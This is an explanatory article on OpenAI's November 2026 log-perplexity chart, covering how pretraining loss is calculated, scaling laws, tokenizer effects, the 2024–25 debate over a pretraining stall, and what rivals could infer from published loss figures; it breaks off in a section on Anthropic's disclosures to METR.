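# OpenAI's published log-perplexity curve, from GPT-3.5 to November 2026

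## What log-perplexity measures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a chart of how well its language models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. The leading AI companies had kept such figures private for years. The chart, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), runs from GPT-3.5 of 2022 to a model that is still unreleased. It plots log-perplexity, which falls as prediction improves. Much of the attention went to the most recent results. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that log-perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it had from 2022 through 2025.

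Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss, is the average penalty for poor predictions of the next piece of text. A lower value means better predictions.

### Base models and held-out data

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is usually a word or part of one, though in code it may be a bracket, an operator or a run of spaces. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 or more. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to one.

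Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text and, at each position, adjusts the model's internal numbers only to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions because the text so far looks like an exam paper.

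Post-training is everything a developer does to the base model after pretraining. Part of it is reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, describes this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka (2026) says roughly, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, that pretraining gives the model its knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it use the knowledge. Pachocki gives pretraining more weight and regards the later methods as mostly ways of harnessing an intelligence that pretraining has already produced.

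Log-perplexity on OpenAI's chart is a property of the base model, so post-training cannot change it. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives a value of about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, even though OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Measuring the finished assistant instead would not help much, because training by reward shifts a model's probabilities toward outputs that earn reward and away from what people ordinarily type. The assistant can therefore get worse at predicting ordinary files while getting better at nearly everything its users want.

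The sample also has to be held-out data, meaning text that the developer keeps out of training to use as a test. A model that has seen a file many times in training can recite it, so its loss on that file reflects memory. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built *Paloma*, a public benchmark for this kind of measurement, and its first guideline is to remove leaked test text from the training data. They searched for exact matches, paragraph by paragraph, and removed any training document that contained one. They did not use this search on code, because code consists almost entirely of short lines that recur everywhere, so a matching line is not evidence of a leak.

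One way to avoid this is to test on a company's private codebase, most of which has presumably never been on the public web, but this works only if the company keeps the sample out of its own training runs. Another is to use new text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tested 19 models with downloadable weights on material that appeared after all their knowledge cutoffs.

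### The calculation

For a test text of N tokens, log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens)

where the sum runs over all N tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, on the basis of everything before it. Perplexity itself is e^L.

Suppose a model has read all but the last line of a function that computes an average. The last line is `return total / count`, which the tokenizer splits into five tokens, counting the line break. The model gives these tokens the following (invented) probabilities.

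| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| return | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| total | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| / | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| count | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| line break | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The penalties add up to 3.558. Dividing by five gives a log-perplexity of 0.712, and e^0.712 gives a perplexity of about 2.04. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among 2.04 equally likely options at each token. On average, that is about as uncertain as a coin flip, although "total" was the only token with that level of uncertainty.

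Because of the logarithm, the penalty rises steeply as the probability approaches zero. If the model had given "count" a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.25, the penalty for that token would have been 2.996, and the average for the line would have risen from 0.712 to 1.034. A probability of zero gives an infinite penalty. Ivanov offers a deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be as capable as you like.

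Raschka describes the quantity on OpenAI's chart as the average negative natural logarithm per token, which is measured in nats. Magnusson and colleagues define the exponent in their perplexity formula the same way. On that reading, four of the values reported by 机器之心 convert as follows.

| Base model | Log-perplexity (nats per token) | Perplexity | Typical probability of the actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
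| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

(The last column is 1 divided by the perplexity, which makes it a geometric mean. The choice of logarithm matters here: if the chart were in base 2, a value of 0.761 would mean a perplexity of 1.69.)

The small difference between 47% and 48% compounds with each token. A gap of 0.029 nats per token adds up to 29 nats over a file of 1,000 tokens, and e^29 is about four trillion. So on a typical file of that length, the unreleased model assigns the text the programmers wrote a probability about four trillion times higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's base model does.

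The improvement also need not be spread evenly across tokens. Much of any program is almost certain given what comes before it, such as closing brackets, indentation and the second half of a long variable name. If nine in ten tokens were already so predictable that neither model could gain anything on them, the whole 0.029 would come from the remaining tenth. The drop on those tokens would average 0.29 nats, making the newer model's probabilities for them about a third higher. An average does not show whether this happened. It also gives a bracket the same weight as the choice of an algorithm, and Magnusson and colleagues found that a small number of very common strings accounted for most of the loss in their data.

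### Prediction as compression

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The equivalence is meant literally and goes back to Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948.

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same model, and the sender wants to transmit the line of code above in as few bits as possible. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. "Return" gets a stretch of length 0.60. The sender keeps that stretch, divides it among the possible second tokens, keeps the half that belongs to "total", and repeats the process for the remaining tokens. After five tokens, the interval has shrunk to 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.95, or 0.0285. The sender then transmits any binary fraction inside it. The receiver uses the same model to make the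 same divisions, checks which stretch contains the number at each step, and recovers the line exactly.

Specifying an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w bits, plus at most a couple for rounding. For a width of 0.0285, that is 5.13 bits, compared with 168 bits to store the line's 21 characters at eight bits each. A model that gave the line a higher probability would produce a wider interval and a shorter message. Conversely, any method that encodes a text in b bits behaves like a predictor that gave the text a probability of 2^−b. Shannon proved that no code can beat this on average, so the best compressor of a body of text would have to contain the best predictor of it.

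Dividing L by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it from nats per token to bits per token. GPT-4o's 0.904 nats become 1.30 bits, and the unreleased model's 0.732 nats become 1.06 bits. If we assume that each token is four bytes (a byte is one character of ordinary code), a million tokens would take up 4 megabytes uncompressed, about 163 kilobytes when compressed with GPT-4o, and about 132 kilobytes with the unreleased model. These compressed sizes exclude the model itself, which the receiver also needs and which is vastly larger than the code.

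This is why Kaplan can define pretraining loss as the ability of a raw model to compress the information in text. It is also the basis for the claim that log-perplexity is related to intelligence. To compress a program below a certain size, a model has to exploit facts beyond spelling, such as that a function called in one place must exist in another, or that a loop that counts down should stop at zero. Whatever inside the model exploits these facts looks a good deal like understanding the program. People dispute how far this argument extends. Raschka finds the correlation between log-perplexity and real-world performance fascinating, but points out that log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts tokens, not whether it succeeds at any task.

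### The loss floor

No model could reach a log-perplexity of zero on real code. A programmer might call a variable "count" or "n", and often nothing earlier in the file settles which. If programmers in that position choose each name half the time, the best a model can do is give each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.693 nats every time. A worse model that gave "count" 0.8 and "n" 0.2 would have a loss of 0.223 nats when "count" came up and 1.609 when "n" did, for an average of 0.916. Training can remove the 0.223-nat difference between the two averages, but not the remaining 0.693.

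The same split holds for a whole text:

L = H + D

Here H, the loss floor, is the entropy of the text, meaning the unpredictability that remains for a perfect predictor with the same context. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree.

Suppose the floor for some sample is 0.60. A fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.88 takes D from 0.30 to 0.28, removing 7% of the removable loss. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 is the same size on the chart but takes D from 0.10 to 0.08, removing 20%. The second fall also requires much more training computation. Loss improves predictably with computation, and in the formulas researchers usually fit, D shrinks as a power of that computation. With an illustrative exponent of 0.1, the first fall would take about twice the computation and the second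 about nine times.

Small drops near the floor are also worth taking seriously because models tend to learn easy regularities first, though this argument is more of a hunch than a theorem. Once a model has mastered brackets and common idioms, what remains in D should include hard things, such as working out what a function has to return from a definition 3,000 lines earlier. But it may also include trivia, such as how OpenAI's engineers like to format their comments, and a model could lower its loss by learning that without becoming much more intelligent.

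Researchers cannot observe the floor directly, so they estimate it by training models of many sizes and extrapolating. The estimate greatly affects how one reads a curve. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, the reported loss fell by 0.143. That drop is 47% of the GPT-4o base model's loss above the floor if the floor for that sample of code is 0.60, but 24% if it is 0.30. The floor also depends on how much context the predictor has, since there is less real uncertainty given the whole repository than given only the current page.

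### The test text and the tokenizer

A loss figure can't be interpreted without knowing what text it was measured on. Magnusson and colleagues measured a single model on two collections of academic papers that covered overlapping material. Its perplexity was 14 on one and 391,171 on the other, or 2.6 and 12.9 nats per token. They suggest that differences in how the collectors processed the files can produce such gaps, even if the papers were written the same way.

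Comparisons between models on one fixed text are more reliable. Ivanov computed losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, and the three sets of results correlated strongly across the 19 models, so a model that did well on one generally did well on the others. Results from individual datasets were less consistent. Noise from small samples may explain part of this. Magnusson and colleagues found that the variance shrinks in inverse proportion to sample size, and they chose a target of one million tokens per source. OpenAI has acknowledged that its sample is fairly small, according to the commentator thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

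Log-perplexity also depends on how the tester feeds in the text. If the tester splits a long file into separate pieces, the model must predict the first tokens of each piece with little or no context, which inflates the result.

The tokenizer is the subtler problem, because log-perplexity is an average per token and different tokenizers split the same file into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a 12,000-byte file equally well, each giving the whole file the same probability and so incurring the same total penalty of 3,000 nats. The first model's tokens average three bytes. The second model's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary with more long strings, so its tokens average four bytes. The first model's log-perplexity is therefore 0.75 nats per token, and the second's is 1.

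| | Shorter tokens | Longer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Total penalty (nats) | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Log-perplexity (nats per token) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Perplexity | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Bits per byte | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The second model looks far worse, even though it is exactly as good, because each of its tokens covers more text and the same total loss is spread over fewer guesses. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, raises this as a practical objection to any limit based on perplexity, since a model that reads single bytes and one with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens will show very different losses at identical capacity. Smaller differences also matter. Tokens just 5% longer would raise a loss of 0.90 to 0.945, a larger shift than the whole reported gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

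The usual remedy is in the table's last row. Instead of dividing the total penalty by the number of tokens, one converts it to bits and divides by the number of bytes:

bits per byte = total penalty in nats ÷ (0.693 × number of bytes)

The number of bytes in a file doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Magnusson and colleagues use this per-byte measure when they have to compare models with different vocabularies, and Ivanov likewise normalized the losses to make them independent of the tokenizer. But Magnusson and colleagues call it only a partial fix and would rather hold the vocabulary constant. One reason is that a model spreads its probability over sequences of tokens, and several sequences can spell the same string. For example, "count" might be one token, or "co" followed by "unt". The standard calculation counts only the probability of the sequence that the tokenizer produces, and the amount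 it leaves out varies with the vocabulary.

OpenAI has changed tokenizers over the period. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, GPT-4o moved to the larger o200k, and thezvi passes on a worry that the chart may not correct for the switch. The problem is worse between companies. Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, runs from 0.313 for its first model down to 0.225, far below anything on OpenAI's chart. A difference in units alone could produce a gap of that size, since 0.90 nats per token equals 0.32 bits per byte at four bytes per token. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

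## From published loss curves to withheld ones, 2020 to 2025

In 2020, loss figures were ordinary research results, and OpenAI published some of the most detailed ones. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", released that January by ten researchers, nearly all at OpenAI, included the fitted curves, the exponents and a description of the test set. Its lead author, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's curve in December 2026, and another author, Dario Amodei, is now Anthropic's CEO. By 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publishing the loss of its latest models.

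### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) studied how a model's loss depends on its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The smallest had 768 parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the largest had 1.5 billion. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers set aside 660 million tokens for testing and reported the loss on them in nats.

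Loss fell along a power law in each of the three quantities, as long as neither of the other two was holding it back. For a model with N parameters, the fit was

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant. The exponent was 0.095 for the amount of data and 0.050 for computation. In a power law, every doubling multiplies the loss by the same factor. Twice the parameters gave a loss about 5% lower, and ten times the computation gave one about 11% lower. These are small returns, but they were very regular. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the network's shape, such as whether it was deep or wide, hardly mattered.

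The team also tested its models on books, Wikipedia and other text that differed from the training data. The loss on this text was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell along with the loss on text like the training data. This gives some support to tracking progress on one fixed test set, as OpenAI does. However, the largest of these models was tiny by present standards, and a company's private code differs more from ordinary web pages than Wikipedia does.

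Taken literally, the 2020 formula sends the loss to zero as the model grows. Its authors knew that this could not be right and wrote that the curve would have to flatten eventually. Two years later, at Google's AI lab DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with an explicit floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss floor. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, which would remain even if training were perfect. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after a finite number of tokens. The researchers estimated E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the final losses of more than 400 training runs, with models from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters.

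This example uses invented round numbers, with E = 1.7, A = 400, B = 1,000, and α and β both 0.3. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a thousand times the computation is enough to train a model a thousand times larger on the same amount of data, or a model about 32 times larger on about 32 times as much data.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
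| Small run | 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.80 | 0.81 | 3.31 |
| 1,000 times the computation, all of it on model size | 1 trillion | 20 billion | 0.10 | 0.81 | 2.61 |
| 1,000 times the computation, split evenly | 32 billion | 632 billion | 0.28 | 0.29 | 2.27 |

In the middle row, the model is so large that its size barely limits it, but the shortage of data limits it as much as before.

The two teams disagreed about how to make this split. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that with ten times the computation, the model should be 5.5 times as large and trained on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by the same factor, a little over three. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the model is. Developers normally lower it gradually over a training run. The 2020 team had used the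 same schedule for all its models, regardless of how much data it was studying. The loss partway through a long schedule, while the learning rate is still high, is worse than it would be at the end of a run designed to stop there. Many of the 2020 models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes another apparent oddity in the 2020 advice, which was to spend mostly on parameters even though data had the larger exponent, so adding data lowers the loss faster. The two facts are compatible because when one source of error shrinks more slowly, its input has to grow more to keep the two in balance. In the 2022 formula, the best model size grows as computation to the power β/(α+β), so a larger exponent for data makes the best model size grow faster with computation. When the exponents are equal, the power is one half and the split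 is even.

DeepMind tested its conclusion with a single large run. Its existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks and took less computation to run because it was smaller.

This was very useful for a company about to spend a great deal on one run. Before starting, the company could train a series of small models, fit the curve, estimate the large model's loss, and choose its size and the amount of data. During the run, a departure from the curve could warn engineers of a bug. The 2020 team had found that even the early part of a training curve roughly predicts the rest.

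*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) examines how well the 2022 formula extrapolates. The formula describes one series of DeepMind's runs well when fitted to all of them, but when fitted only to the smaller runs, it predicts the larger ones less accurately, and the error grows with the gap in computation. A good fit to past runs is therefore weak evidence that the formula will predict the loss of a run a thousand times larger.

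Even in this open period, labs sometimes published a curve without the numbers behind it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, had to partially reconstruct the dataset of losses before it could check DeepMind's fit.

### GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 along with the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, a long account of the model's performance. The report graphs the final loss of GPT-4 and a series of smaller models on a dataset of internal OpenAI code that the company had kept out of the training set. OpenAI described the dataset as convenient and large, and said it chose loss because loss is less noisy than other measures across models of very different sizes.

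To make the prediction, OpenAI fitted the smaller models' results to

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training computation, b is negative, and c is the loss floor. This is simpler than DeepMind's formula, because it assumes that the developer has already settled how to divide the computation between model size and data. The smaller models used the same training method as GPT-4 but at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI said that it made the prediction shortly after the large run began and used no partial results from it. On the graph, a dotted line through the smaller models continues down to GPT-4's actual loss and meets it almost exactly.

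This was a much longer extrapolation than the ones the 2022 formula predicts poorly. OpenAI had an advantage because it had designed its training methods to behave the same way at every scale. Still, this was one successful prediction, and OpenAI published it after learning the result.

The vertical axis showed loss in bits per word, where "word" probably means token. Readers could estimate GPT-4's loss from the graph but had little to compare it with. The horizontal axis gave computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's own, and nobody outside the company had the test data. The report also left out the model's size, the amount of computation, the hardware, the makeup of the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to share more technical details with some third parties, who could advise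 it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

OpenAI also tried to predict a measure closer to usefulness, GPT-4's success rate on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems that a model solves by writing short Python functions. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The predictions were nearly all good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI added that some abilities remained hard to predict, and that performance on an individual problem could get worse as models grew.

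The test behind the 2026 chart is very similar to the 2023 test. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019 and has used held-out internal code since GPT-3.5. The two samples may differ, though, because OpenAI called the 2023 one large and has reportedly described the 2026 one as fairly small.

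In the report, OpenAI said it hoped that registering performance predictions before large training runs would become a common goal in the field. It published no comparable loss figure for a later model until November 2026. By then, the lack of such figures had made one of the main arguments about AI progress very hard to settle.

### The argument over a stall in pretraining

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left that year, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. News reports that autumn described a wider slowdown at the leading companies, and many of the reports mentioned scaling laws.

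It was often unclear what had slowed down. Loss might have stopped following the predicted curve, which would have been a failure of the scaling laws. Or it might have been falling on schedule while scores on other tests rose more slowly. Or perhaps researchers felt that the next model was a smaller step than GPT-4 had been. A step too small for users to notice could still be consistent with the scaling laws. With the 2020 exponent for computation, a model that used ten times as much computation and matched the curve exactly would have a loss only 11% lower. No formula predicted how much that would help someone drafting an email or fixing a bug.

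GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025, was the obvious test case. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow notes that every model OpenAI had released in the two years since GPT-4 had been smaller than it. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4. Hours before the release, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that it was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm".

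The public evidence looked less impressive. The Information reported that CEO Sam Altman called GPT-4.5 a "giant, expensive model" that would not "crush benchmarks". Fortune (2025) reported that it cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, and that OpenAI first wrote in its technical paper that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" but deleted the line within hours. According to tmychow, the launch video drew attention to how little the model improved on GPT-4o and to its weaker results than o3-mini, which was 50 times cheaper. About six weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5.

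None of this shows that pretraining had stalled. OpenAI had trained o3-mini, like o1, to reason before answering, so comparing it with GPT-4.5 measures post-training as well as pretraining. GPT-4o had also benefited from post-training that the original GPT-4 lacked, so comparing it with GPT-4.5 understates the improvement from a larger base model. A high price is a reason not to use a model, whatever its loss. Separating these effects would require the base models' losses, and preferably the amount of computation used to train each, but OpenAI published neither. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

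Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 was the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. It attributed this to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. That decision is consistent with pretraining having stopped working, but also with OpenAI having found a cheaper way to improve its products for the time being.

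OpenAI did not publish the loss figures that could have helped show whether pretraining was plateauing until its 2026 chart, which puts GPT-4.5 below GPT-4o. Raschka was glad that one of the closed companies had finally released information supporting the view that it was not.

### The "monorepo loss"

OpenAI had come close to discussing its internal figures in 2025, in a video conversation about how it trained GPT-4.5. Altman spoke with three people who had worked on the model, including Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect. The fullest excerpts are in Glenn K. Lockwood's notes, *GPT 4.5*, which transcribe them roughly.

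An OpenAI staff member explained why the company did not rely on human exams. A model trained on the whole internet may have seen the questions or very similar ones. The main approach in the field was therefore to measure how well the model compressed good text it had not seen. This measure could still mislead researchers if the test text was too similar to the training data. A change to the training method that only helped the model memorize would then look like a gain in intelligence, and researchers would keep it.

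Test data leaking into training matters more for scaling laws than for a single score. If larger models memorize the leaked text more easily, the loss will fall faster with scale than it should, and the forecast for the next run will be too optimistic. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on the same video, the staff said that scaling laws depend heavily on the choice of metric, and that they took great care to keep all test data out of training.

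OpenAI used its own code as held-out data. The company knew that its codebase was, in one speaker's words, "not out there", and still considered it the best held-out data it had after trying many alternatives. Another speaker replied, "we joke that a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single repository that holds all of a company's code. The joke suggests that by 2025 this loss had become a standard way to rank models inside OpenAI, some time before Pachocki presented it to the public as a measure of intelligence.

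The staff also described the discovery behind the GPT series as having two parts. The first is that test loss falls predictably with scale, and the second is that a lower test loss somehow brings greater intelligence in ways that are hard to specify in advance. GPT-4.5 had abilities nobody on the team had expected, and they attributed its common sense and feel for nuance to the small further improvement in test loss. Scaling laws support only the first part, and the second was mostly an observation about models the team had used. In the same conversation, though, the staff suggested that scaling should keep working because the useful concepts in the world's data are sparse and follow a power law, so larger models that train for longer keep finding rarer ones.

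Lockwood was not convinced, and called GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", arguing that the model was too expensive for what it offered, that nobody cared about it, and that Altman stopped talking about the imminent arrival of superintelligence soon after it came out. These are reasons to doubt that a lower loss was worth the price, but they don't show that the loss missed its forecast, and the staff's account suggests that it did not. Elsewhere in the notes, Lockwood writes more carefully that test loss has no straightforward relationship with how good a model seems to people.

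OpenAI's staff said that research through GPT-4 had mostly lacked computation, but that from GPT-4.5 on it lacked some kinds of data much more. In DeepMind's formula, the term B/D^β shrinks as the amount of training data, D, grows. If a developer runs out of new text, D stops growing, so the term stops shrinking. The loss then cannot fall below E + B/D^β, however large the model becomes, even though the scaling law still holds perfectly.

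Researchers can get around this by finding ways to learn more from each token, which means a smaller B or a larger β. One speaker expected them to accumulate such gains, "10% here, 20% there", as they had done for decades with computation, and thought it would be a little foolish to predict a wall without a specific reason. The speakers had access to the curves and said which measure of loss OpenAI tracked, but they did not give its value for GPT-4.5.

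### Open models

Developers of open models kept publishing loss curves while the largest American companies withheld theirs. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model with downloadable weights (its trained parameters). Its technical report plotted the loss step by step through pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens. The smooth curve was worth showing off because sudden spikes in the loss can ruin an expensive run.

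Researchers also kept publishing scaling laws. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies DeepMind's formula to diffusion language models, which produce text by repeatedly refining a masked or noisy draft rather than writing one token after another. The paper fits the formula's five constants to the final losses of its own training runs and finds exponents similar to those of ordinary language models, so the best model size and amount of data should grow at similar rates. But at any given budget, a diffusion model should be smaller than DeepMind's rule recommends and train on 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data. The method and the fit are public, so other researchers can check this result or use it to plan a run.

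If a model's weights are downloadable, anyone with enough hardware can calculate its loss on a text of their choice, as Ivanov did, even if the developer has not published a loss figure. But most downloadable models have been through post-training, so this works best when the developer also releases the base model.

However, open results could not settle the argument about OpenAI. Kimi K2's smooth loss curve shows that one company's training recipe worked at one scale. GPT-4.5 used a different recipe and much more computation, so Kimi K2's curve cannot show whether GPT-4.5's loss matched the prediction from OpenAI's smaller models.

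## Why a company keeps its pretraining loss secret

Companies guarded their loss figures closely, even though a loss figure includes no code, training data or description of the training method. 机器之心 writes that the loss curve was long the leading labs' most sensitive piece of research information, because it reflects the quality of a company's data, model architecture and algorithms. Pachocki writes that publishing OpenAI's figures "took some consideration", since they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. How much a competitor learns from them depends mostly on what it already knows.

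### What a rival could infer

A company deciding whether to pay for a pretraining run far larger than its last one can fit a scaling law to its small runs, but the fit may fail at the new scale. If a competitor has just finished a run of that size, the competitor's loss is evidence about whether such runs still work. In early 2025, for example, a rival who knew that the loss was 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.876 for GPT-4.5 would have known that the larger model predicted OpenAI's code better. With a rough estimate of the computation used to train each model, the rival could also have checked whether the drop was about as large as a scaling law would predict.

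A rival would also want to know how many months behind it is, which requires the whole curve. In the trend that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's figures, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the rival's best base model were 0.029 worse than OpenAI's, which is the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model of November 2026, it would be about 16 months behind at the old pace but about ten weeks behind at the new one.

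Measuring such a gap is difficult, though, because the rival doesn't have OpenAI's test code. The rival could test its model on its own code instead, and use OpenAI's public o200k tokenizer to convert the result into OpenAI's units. But one company's code may be easier to predict than the other's, and an error of a few percent would obscure a gap of 0.029.

The curve can also show which kinds of research are working. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning, but competitors could not be sure whether it had also improved the base model. From the two models' identical loss of 0.904, they could have inferred that it probably had not, and that nearly all of the gain came from post-training. This would have been very useful in 2024 to a company choosing between a bigger pretraining run and more reinforcement learning, but by late 2026 it was mostly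 of historical interest.

If the loss drops sharply without a matching increase in computation, the company has found better data or better methods. The curve doesn't reveal what they are, but rivals often have some idea of what the company is working on from its job advertisements, papers and former employees. A research team that has failed twice with an idea may try a third time if it suspects that someone else made it work. A flat curve could also save a rival from copying an expensive failure.

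Finally, a base model exists before the product does, because the developer still has to post-train it, test it and decide whether to sell it. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool partly because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Competitors who saw OpenAI's 0.732 in November could tell that OpenAI already had a stronger base model than Astra's, and could adjust their own launch dates and prices. They still didn't know how much post-training would add or whether OpenAI would release the model.

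### From loss to effective compute

The most valuable inference is probably about effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods and data. It is the amount of computation that an older recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. The scaling law that OpenAI used for GPT-4 can be written as

L = E + kC^(−α)

where E is the loss floor, C is effective compute, and k and α are constants. Subtracting E from both sides leaves the removable part of the loss, kC^(−α). Dividing the older model's removable loss by the newer model's cancels k, and solving for the ratio of effective compute gives

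C₂/C₁ = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α)

Suppose the loss falls from 0.913 to 0.761, the value reported for GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the floor E is 0.5 and α is 0.1 (both invented). The removable loss then falls from 0.413 to 0.261, a ratio of 1.58. Raising 1.58 to the tenth power gives about 100, so the newer model has about 100 times the effective compute. If E is 0.6 instead, the removable loss falls from 0.313 to 0.161, a ratio of 1.94, and the newer model has about 770 times the effective compute.

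The exponent matters even more than the floor. Here is the same fall in loss under nine combinations of the two.

| Assumed loss floor | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 300 times | 17 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 9,700 times | 98 times | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 590,000 times | 770 times | 28 times |

An outsider who can't choose among these cells has learned very little about effective compute. A rival that has trained its own series of models on code can learn much more. If its fits give an exponent of 0.1 and a floor between 0.48 and 0.52, the answer lies between about 75 and 130 times, which is good enough for planning.

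The rival can learn more if it knows roughly how much actual computation each run used, perhaps by estimating the capacity of the competitor's data centers. If the newer run used five times as much computation as the older one, better methods and data account for the remaining factor of 20. If the rival's own recipe improved by a factor of only eight over the same period, it is missing improvements that amount to a factor of 2.5. It could match the competitor by using 2.5 times as much computation, or look for the improvements it missed.

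So a company has more reason to hide loss and computation together than to hide either alone. Cotra and Denain plot OpenAI's loss against release date, which leaves rivals to guess the computation.

This calculation assumes that a single curve describes both models. If the newer model's training data included more code, or more code in OpenAI's style, its loss on OpenAI's code would drop more than its general improvement would explain, and the rival would overestimate the newer model. Even a well-informed rival can't rule this out from the loss alone.

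### Anthropic's redactions in November 2026

Anthropic was guarding information of this kind less than three weeks before OpenAI published its curve. On 5 November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR staff had spent eleven weeks on the work and interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR lists what Anthropic let it see, including metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the commentator who blogs as thezvi.)

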